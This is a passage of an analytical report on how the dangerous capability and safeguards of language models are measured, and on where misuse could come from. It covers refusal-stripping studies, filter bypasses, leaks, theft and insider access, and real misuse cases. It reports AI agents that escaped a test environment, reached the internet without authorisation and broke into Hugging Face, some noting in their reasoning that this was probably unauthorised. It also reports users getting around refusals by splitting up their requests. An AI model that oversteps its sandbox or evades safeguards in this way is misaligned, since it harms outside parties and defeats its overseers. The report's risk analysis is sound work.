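Bowen and colleagues had no access to the private helpful-only versions of the products they wanted to compare, so they estimated dangerous knowledge indirectly. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related chemistry that were mild enough that the finished products almost never refused them. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. Their summary of the work, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), treats accuracy above 60% as dangerous and compliance above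 20% as weak refusal.

| Product | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests | What the two results would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Suitable for controlled online use if OpenAI protects the weights |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even with public weights |
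| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even with public weights |

o1 and GPT-4o appeared to know about equally much, yet GPT-4o complied at least three times as often. Knowledge tests alone would have missed that difference, and refusal tests alone would have made o1 look as harmless as Gemini.

The verdicts depend on thresholds that Bowen and colleagues call arbitrary. If 80% accuracy were acceptable, none of the four products would count as dangerous, and GPT-4o would be classed as safe to release but poorly safeguarded. The compliance figures also come from only 39 requests, so 10–15% means four to six answers. All four products are now far behind the leading models, and the study is more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging current risk.

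The same team could test each of Meta's open Llama 3 models before and after further training removed most of its refusals.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy, before and after | Refused dangerous chemistry requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% → 23% | 74% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% |

Removing the refusals barely changed the models' knowledge. The smallest model scored no better than guessing, so its refusals had been withholding very little. The largest model had the most knowledge but had originally refused the least, so the safeguards were weaker for the model where they mattered more.

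### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

A safeguard matters more when the model behind it knows more. To express this as a single number, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, multiply the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

A hypothetical model can answer 80% of dangerous questions correctly. It complies with 5% of harmful requests with its safeguards on and 95% without them.

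With safeguards: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04

Without safeguards: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference, 0.72, the safety gap. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases, but its score is 19 times as high without the safeguards. If removing the safeguards doesn't change accuracy, the gap equals accuracy multiplied by the change in compliance, so it grows as models become more accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, which they tested with multiple-choice biology questions and dangerous biology requests. Larger models answered more questions correctly, and models of every size readily complied with the requests once their safeguards were removed.

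Accuracy multiplied by compliance rate is a crude measure. A model with 80% accuracy that complies 5% of the time scores 0.04, the same as one with 5% accuracy that complies 80% of the time. The first would be a serious danger if someone stole it, while the second would mostly give wrong answers. Multiplying also assumes that a model is as likely to be right about the requests it refuses as about the ones it answers. But developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, and a model's knowledge of those subjects may be better or worse than average.

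Recognising the right option on a list is also easier than writing a correct answer. Removing Llama 3.1 8B's refusals raised its combined score, multiple-choice accuracy multiplied by compliance, from about 0.11 to 0.48. But when Bowen and colleagues checked the answers it wrote to the dangerous chemistry requests, the share that were correct fell from 18% to 15%. They trust that measure less because their automatic grader sometimes contradicted itself. Still, the result suggests that removing refusals can make a model far more compliant without making it much more useful. The combined score also does not measure uplift.

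### System cards in 2026

Developers have reported more since then. Anthropic now often sells one model in two forms, which allows some comparisons, but the published results still mostly measure ability and protection in different ways.

Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 from the helpful-only version. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure, but treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical education who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judges that the model can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon of either kind.

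These scores put the model among those with a dangerous ability, so the safety of the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, depends on the safeguards Anthropic has built around it. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and Anthropic considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible". The virology tests aimed to measure the model's ability without the safeguards, so the scores can't show how much help a Fable user could get.

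In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run an influence operation (a campaign to manipulate public opinion) by itself, while the fully trained version refused to try. Low ability combined with refusal is the safest of FAR.AI's four combinations. Two months later, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had become too easy and partly because the targets were simulated people.

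Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds the earlier Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests. The additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 block many dual-use tasks but let every user search source code for flaws. They deliberately remove only part of the model's cybersecurity ability, because people who fix software also need to find its flaws.

The most direct comparison shows how safeguards affect honest users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), points out that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The two models have identical weights, but the cyber safeguards interfered with ordinary tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

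### How well the filters work

Fable 5 was the first model that Anthropic sold in this way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a filter flagged a question, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company admitted that they sometimes caught harmless requests.

Anthropic had to adjust Fable 5's safeguards twice within two months. After someone reported a way to bypass them, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic withdrew the model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new filter that blocked the reported bypass "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, cutting the number of blocks by about 85% because too many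 fell on harmless work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

| Published figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of sessions | How often the filters triggered at launch | How many of those sessions were harmful, and how many harmful ones the filters missed |
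| Over 99% | How often a new filter blocked one known bypass | How well it blocks others |
| About 85% fewer blocks | How far Anthropic loosened the biology filters | Whether more harmful requests now get through |
| 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench | The cost of Fable 5.1's cyber filters in unrelated work | How much harm the filters prevent |

To judge a filter, an outsider would need to know what share of harmful requests it stops and what share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake. None of these figures provides either. Because very few users mean harm, even a good filter will mostly stop innocent people. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious and the filters trigger in 5% of all sessions. Even if they caught every malicious one, 49,900 of the 50,000 flagged sessions would be harmless. These false alarms give a company a strong commercial reason to loosen its filters, as Anthropic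 did.

No safeguard published so far stops every harmful request, but a provider that runs the model itself can respond when one fails. Anthropic's new filter protected every copy of Fable 5 at once because they all ran on computers Anthropic controlled. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

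### A benchmark for terrorism

Most published figures come from the companies that sell the models, but *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit. It reports the first results of a benchmark that the nonprofit built with its own money. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models from around the world, most of them open-weight, to requests based on how terrorists operate.

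The models fully refused 57% of the requests. Another 15% of the answers opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a tester who looked only at the opening words would have counted 72% as refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* used this kind of count for Llama 3.1 8B, so its refusal rates may also be too high. About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

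Tech Against Terrorism warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", because how serious the help is matters more than how often a model refuses. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third in some other weapon categories. Developers had apparently concentrated on the subjects they expected people to ask about.

Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The two models from the French company Mistral ranked next worst, although they still had whatever safeguards Mistral had given them. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Falcon3 is an open-weight model, so publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model comply. But its ranking would mean little for a copy that someone had stripped.

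The pilot probably understates what a determined person could get. Each test was a single question in English with no second attempt, and the pilot covered 26 of roughly 150 kinds of misuse. On the other hand, the graders judged only text, and nobody tested whether the answers would have helped a person do anything. The benchmark can't show how often terrorists use these models, though the organisation keeps a separate list of real cases.

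*Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a larger run in October 2026, in which 60% of more than 130 models failed, including every model whose refusals had been stripped out. Llama 3.1 8B provides the cleanest comparison of one model with and without its refusals. The original scored 97 out of 100 for safety, and a stripped version scored about 3. Meta responded that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal use.

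The 60% and the pilot's results measure different things, so the 60% is not necessarily worse. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. That standard is hard to meet when a test has hundreds of requests. Suppose 200 of them concern mass casualties and a model gives a complete answer to one in 200 on average. The chance that it will do so at least once is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, so a model that almost always refuses would still be more likely to fail than to pass. The standard makes sense for subjects on which a single answer could lead to many deaths, but a model that fails may be nearly as cautious as one that passed, or may help with everything. The overall rate also depends on how many stripped models the organisation chose to include.

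Models stripped of their safeguards are easy to find. Kitson reports that in September the group counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised AI without censorship or safety measures. Many may be copies or small variants of the same few models, so the count measures availability rather than the number of capable stripped models.

### The worst case for gpt-oss

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can find out in advance what an attacker might turn it into. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a nearly finished version of the larger model to stop refusing requests. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed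 an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed-weight model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which it would expect a model to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

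In biology, the safeguards had a clear effect on one of OpenAI's four tests, a set of long questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Refusals had made little difference on the other three tests, which look harmless. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the four tests and lost on the rest, and it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests and found the altered model about equal to o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model when that model could search the web.

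The cybersecurity results were different. The original model had never refused in these tests, so removing its refusals changed nothing. The specialised training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. None of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues traced most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon.

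According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, and that finding contributed to the decision to release it.

The study is still one of the most thorough of its kind, but some of its comparisons are uneven. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were. Correcting for this would make the added risk from gpt-oss even smaller. They may also have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss itself, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They recognised the problem with marginal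 risk that the Mythos case later exposed, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Kimi K3

Open-weight models had become much better at cyberattacks by the following summer. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The ExploitBench benchmark measures whether a model can build working attacks when given known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser.

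| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 tasks | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 11 on average | 28.5 on average |

The average for the US models on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable private models had completed it in six and seven of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so UK AISI / CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems once someone gives it initial access and tells it to attack.

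Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the private US models with their outer safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. An ordinary customer therefore might not be able to reproduce the 76%, while anyone could get Kimi K3's 32% by asking. The weaker model might be more useful to a criminal without special access, but the evaluation doesn't settle this because it has no scores for the US models with their safeguards on.

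### What these results can tell us about base models

Every model in these tests had been through post-training, but a finding that one lacks a dangerous ability still carries over fairly well to its base model. If a helpful-only version cannot do something after serious elicitation, the base model almost certainly can't do it reliably either, because it has had less training and is harder to direct. The altered gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack without hints, so an attacker with only its base model would have had little chance of running one. This inference can fail because helpful-only models sometimes refuse or underperform, and because reinforcement learning can make a model lose some of the rarer solutions its base version could produce, as Yue and colleagues found.

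A finding that a model has a dangerous ability is harder to apply to its base model. Mythos 5.1's score on virology questions probably depends a good deal on knowledge from pretraining, so its base model may also know enough to be dangerous. Long virology tasks and network attacks require an agent to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. In ordinary software repair, post-training roughly doubled one recent base model's success rate. A base model could therefore score well below the helpful-only model on these agentic tasks, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

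Compliance rates from stripped models don't apply to base models. The stripped models in the terrorism pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but the Olmo base model that Burnat and Davidson tested often neither refused nor helped. Using 1 minus the refusal rate as a base model's compliance rate would therefore make the accuracy-times-compliance product far too high. Dombrowski and colleagues note that their toolkit is meant for chat models and may need changes before it can test base models. It would at least have to count only the answers that address the request.

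## Who can reach a model before it is finished?

A base model can help a criminal only if the criminal can get access to it, which could happen in four ways. The developer may publish the weights, someone may leak or steal them, an employee may use the model from inside the company, or the developer may give access to outside testers and contractors. Outsiders get their own copy when the weights are published, leaked or stolen, whereas employees, testers and contractors usually work with a model that stays on the developer's computers.

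### Published base models

People don't need to steal a base model if its developer has published it. Many leading developers of open-weight models published base versions in 2025 and early 2026, though some held back the base versions of their strongest models.

| Model | Released | Total weights | Is there a public base version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Up to 27 billion | Yes |
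| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Up to 400 billion | Yes |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3 | April 2025 | Up to 235 billion | Only for some smaller models |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Yes |
| Z.AI's GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Up to 355 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | August 2025 | Up to 117 billion | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 671 billion | Yes |
| Ai2's Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Up to 32 billion | Yes |
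| Arcee AI's Trinity Large | January 2026 | 398 billion | Yes |

Moonshot offered Kimi K2's base version to researchers and companies that wanted full control over fine-tuning, while Arcee released a base model to help people study pretraining. Developers have said less about why they hold base models back. Alibaba is unlikely to have done so for safety, because it published finished versions of the same models, and anyone can strip the refusals from those. A commercial motive seems more plausible, since a base model gives rivals a better starting point for their own products. Meta has gone further and stopped publishing any weights for some models. According to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights.

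The largest models need expensive hardware. The memory needed just to hold a model is roughly

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight.

Kimi K2 and its successor K2.5 each have 1 trillion weights, about 2.5 times as many as Arcee's model (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). At one byte per weight, each model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would require 13 of them. Running the model on 16 processors rented at $3 an hour each would cost $48 an hour, which even a small criminal group could afford for a short job.

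Training a model takes much more memory than running it. The standard way to fine-tune every weight needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the program also has to store the adjustments it is making. A model with 1 trillion weights would need 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Other methods use less memory by training only a small set of added weights, but they still require skill. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for someone who has to train a base model for long tasks than for someone who downloads a stripped model that others have prepared.

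### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of a language model involved base models. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of four base models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. The models had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

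Many people expected a wave of spam and phishing. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warning that people could use the model for fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. They asked how the company had assessed these risks before releasing it.

LLaMA soon became much easier to use. Within about two weeks of the leak, Stanford researchers had created Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, at a cost of less than $600. Hobbyists also got versions of LLaMA running on laptops. If a model with dangerous abilities had leaked in the same way, its lack of instruction training would not have protected the public for long.

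The documented harm was much smaller than people had feared. In June 2023 the Washington Post reported that people were using LLaMA to build sexually explicit chatbots, but no one appears to have publicly traced a major crime to the leaked files. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on open models in early 2024 and found that most of the studies they checked had not shown that such models increased the risk of misuse.

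This record is only weak evidence that a leak today would be harmless. Nobody can monitor what people do with a private copy, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Meta also released Llama 2, a better model, for anyone to download in July 2023, so the leaked version soon became unnecessary. Most importantly, the best models of 2026 can find serious flaws in operating systems and help experts with difficult virology, which LLaMA could not do.

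### Theft

A company that keeps its model's weights private has to guard them against very different kinds of thieves. In a 2024 report, the American research institute RAND argued that someone who obtained a model's weights could abuse it almost without restraint. The thief would also avoid paying for the data and computing power used to make it.

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the report. The report also estimates how feasible each attack would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and defines five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 organised cybercriminals, and level 5 even the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

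On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, well short of the top level (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3 and that this was far below what they would need against China.

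Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic acknowledges much of the problem in its own August 2026 risk report. As Faisal recounts, the company excludes sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its current protections. It adds that no leading developer can yet defend against these attackers.

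If these assessments are right, an ordinary criminal group would probably fail to steal a frontier model, but a state might succeed. A state could also pay for the training that a base model lacks. It might well keep the model secret and use it for spying, so a theft would not necessarily give terrorists or fraudsters access to it.

A base model may be somewhat easier to protect than the product made from it. A company has to put the finished weights on many computers to serve its customers, but it can keep the base weights on a few. But pretraining also produces many saved versions, such as the hundreds published for K2-Horizon, and the developer has to protect or delete each useful one.

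Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach RAND's highest security level. Some of the work, such as constructing buildings and buying specialised hardware, requires years of planning, so a company that waits until it has a dangerous model may be too late to protect it this way.

Thieves can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier framework to research methods and design know-how, and finds 44 ways to attack them. These secrets are harder to protect than weights, because a spy might learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. But a thief who has only the know-how must still pay for pretraining, a cost that stealing a base model mostly avoids.

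Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on a finished product's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The copier doesn't get the original weights or an unfinished model, and the provider's filters can block dangerous answers before anyone trains on them. But distillation reduces the advantage of stealing a model, since a rival can get part of the benefit more easily.

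### A developer's own staff

Employees use new models long before the public does, and some of those models never go on sale. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company used one of them, Model 2, heavily in-house in summer 2026 for coding, AI agents and producing data. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

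Protections inside the companies can also be weaker than those around their products. Research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written a paper with senior OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, told Gioino that developers have often not deployed internal safeguards (*We can't trust them completely*, 2026). Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards need to cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. Anthropic accepts that insider misuse is a risk, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes the goal of preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself".

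These sources show that employees have the opportunity to misuse unreleased models, but none describes an employee who used one to attack anybody. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more than two dozen sources see a dangerous and growing gap between the power of AI and people's ability to control it. Their fear is mainly about the models, and it gives little evidence of whether a colleague might use one to commit a crime.

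The absence of known cases is hard to interpret because a company might not notice a careful employee's misuse, or might notice it and not announce it. Much of what the public knows comes from Anthropic's risk reports, and thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not have to disclose some of the more alarming material in them.

The employees with the best access to base weights may also be the hardest to guard against. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic used the term "sophisticated insider" for someone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. The company's August 2026 report places such insiders, among other attackers, outside the scope of its protections. An employee who only wanted to sell a copy might take a base model as readily as a helpful-only one.

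### Contractors, testers and partners

Post-training often requires outsiders to use a model before it is finished. Labelers ranked InstructGPT's replies, for example, and developers now hire far more people for such work. Anthropic's August report describes a serious failure to protect this access. According to The Next Web, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

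An internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had no routine way to find suspicious conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the first tier of attacker in Anthropic's classification. Anthropic thinks someone with hostile intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of them.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during those 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmful and innocent uses.

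Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably had not increased the risk in the real world. That seems reasonable, but the review relied on a model to recognise suspicious questions, and an expert could have asked for help in terms that sounded like ordinary biology. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low, and said it now thought other undiscovered gaps of this kind were more likely. The failure was in an outer filter, so it does not mean that 50,000 contractors had a base model.

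Outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most closely restricted models. In April 2026 a small group got in, partly because one member worked for a contractor, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says this happened on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

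The August report describes what may be the same breach. A few contractors used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights.

In January 2024, a model made by the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had given the customer a copy of the weights, so it could not contain the leak by closing an account. The leaked model had already had instruction training, so it was more convenient to use than LLaMA had been.

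Independent testers also need access, often with some safeguards off. The British and American institutes had such access when they compared private American models with Kimi K3. Developers can limit the number of testers, keep the weights on their own computers and monitor the tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes practices it has developed for third-party evaluators and changes to its own containment and monitoring. Published accounts of outside testing mostly cover finished and helpful-only models, so there is little evidence that developers regularly give testers private base models.

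### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model harmed another company without any outsider gaining access to the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models' cybersecurity skills with some safeguards off. AI agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

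An internal research prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models, played a smaller part. The agents were looking for answers to the test problems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised.

OpenAI's technical report says that the filters on its products would have flagged the models' outputs as unsafe, and that a second model used to review risky actions would have caught most of the dangerous ones. In a later experiment, the prototype was more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products. The company also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before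 the break-in.

These claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested them after the event, when it knew what to look for and had used hindsight to improve its monitoring during the investigation. Staff may also detect a problem without stopping it. According to the technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity tests and decided that they did not need to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

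Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, left internal tests and reached outside companies.

The incident shows that an undeployed model can do harm outside the company that built it, as METR had argued. It was a case of misalignment rather than misuse, but OpenAI warns that people may deliberately use models with similar abilities for attacks.

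The prototype was also not a base model, since it had been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes part of its behaviour to that stage. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around the limits of its environment, and it tried to do so more often as training went on. In this case, post-training seems to have made the model more dangerous than it was after pretraining.

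## Where has recorded misuse come from?

Most publicly recorded misuse of language models involves finished products. AI companies report on people they have banned, and police and prosecutors sometimes disclose that a suspect used a chatbot. Public records contain much less about stripped models and almost nothing about base models.

### What a provider sees

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, propaganda, fraud and weapons design. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

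One group of hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The group used Claude to build phishing sites, run commands on victims' computers and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also checked whether security products detected its malware, and modified any that was detected. Anthropic writes that none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. Claude mainly did work that would once have needed a team.

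In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80–90% of the work. By 2026, the company was finding the same way of working in every kind of attacker it investigated, including a lone French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 organisations.

A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell's members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the cell through its own investigations into suspected weapons work and banned the accounts. By then the cell had built simulation tools that run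 without Claude.

In a biology case from May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The developer had set up the platform to send a competitor's model any questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The case shows people getting around a product's controls for risky research, but it does not establish that anyone was trying to build a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

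Some of these cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that refusals cannot stop a harmful project made up of ordinary requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. In a dating fraud run from China, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. No single conversation revealed the deception, so Anthropic had to look at whole accounts to detect it.

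Anthropic's investigators do not find every case of misuse themselves. The company first learned of a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic from an outside group that investigates the Wagner mercenary network. Only Anthropic can judge how much Claude contributed in each case, because outsiders cannot read the conversations.

### Plots and attacks

Tech Against Terrorism, the nonprofit behind the benchmark of 27 models, also tracks real incidents. According to a summary by the German crime-prevention organisation Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), the tracker counts publicly known cases of terrorist, extremist or other mass violence in which someone used AI for practical help with a plot or attack. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker leaves out people who only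 used AI to make propaganda. It doesn't require evidence that an attack would have failed without AI, so the death toll doesn't show how many deaths AI caused.

One of the deadliest recent attacks with a reported link to a chatbot took place near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists three smaller cases from 2025:

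- In January, a man who died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas had used generative AI in his planning.
- In May, a 16-year-old who stabbed people at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, had used it to prepare and to draft a manifesto.
- In June, a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York said that he had "used AI" to help make it.

GNET finds it hard to tell what difference AI made in any of these cases. A suspect's chat history shows what he asked, but investigators would also need to know what he could already do and what he would have found with a search engine.

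*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. This is fewer than the tracker's total, probably in large part because ICCT's count covers only those two regions.

The best evidence from elsewhere comes from interviews that Cambridge University researchers conducted with Boko Haram militants. According to ICCT, the militants described using chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics, and found the safeguards easy to get around. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes the researcher Antonia Juelich as writing that the group's use of AI "remains conventional". Some former members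 told her that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

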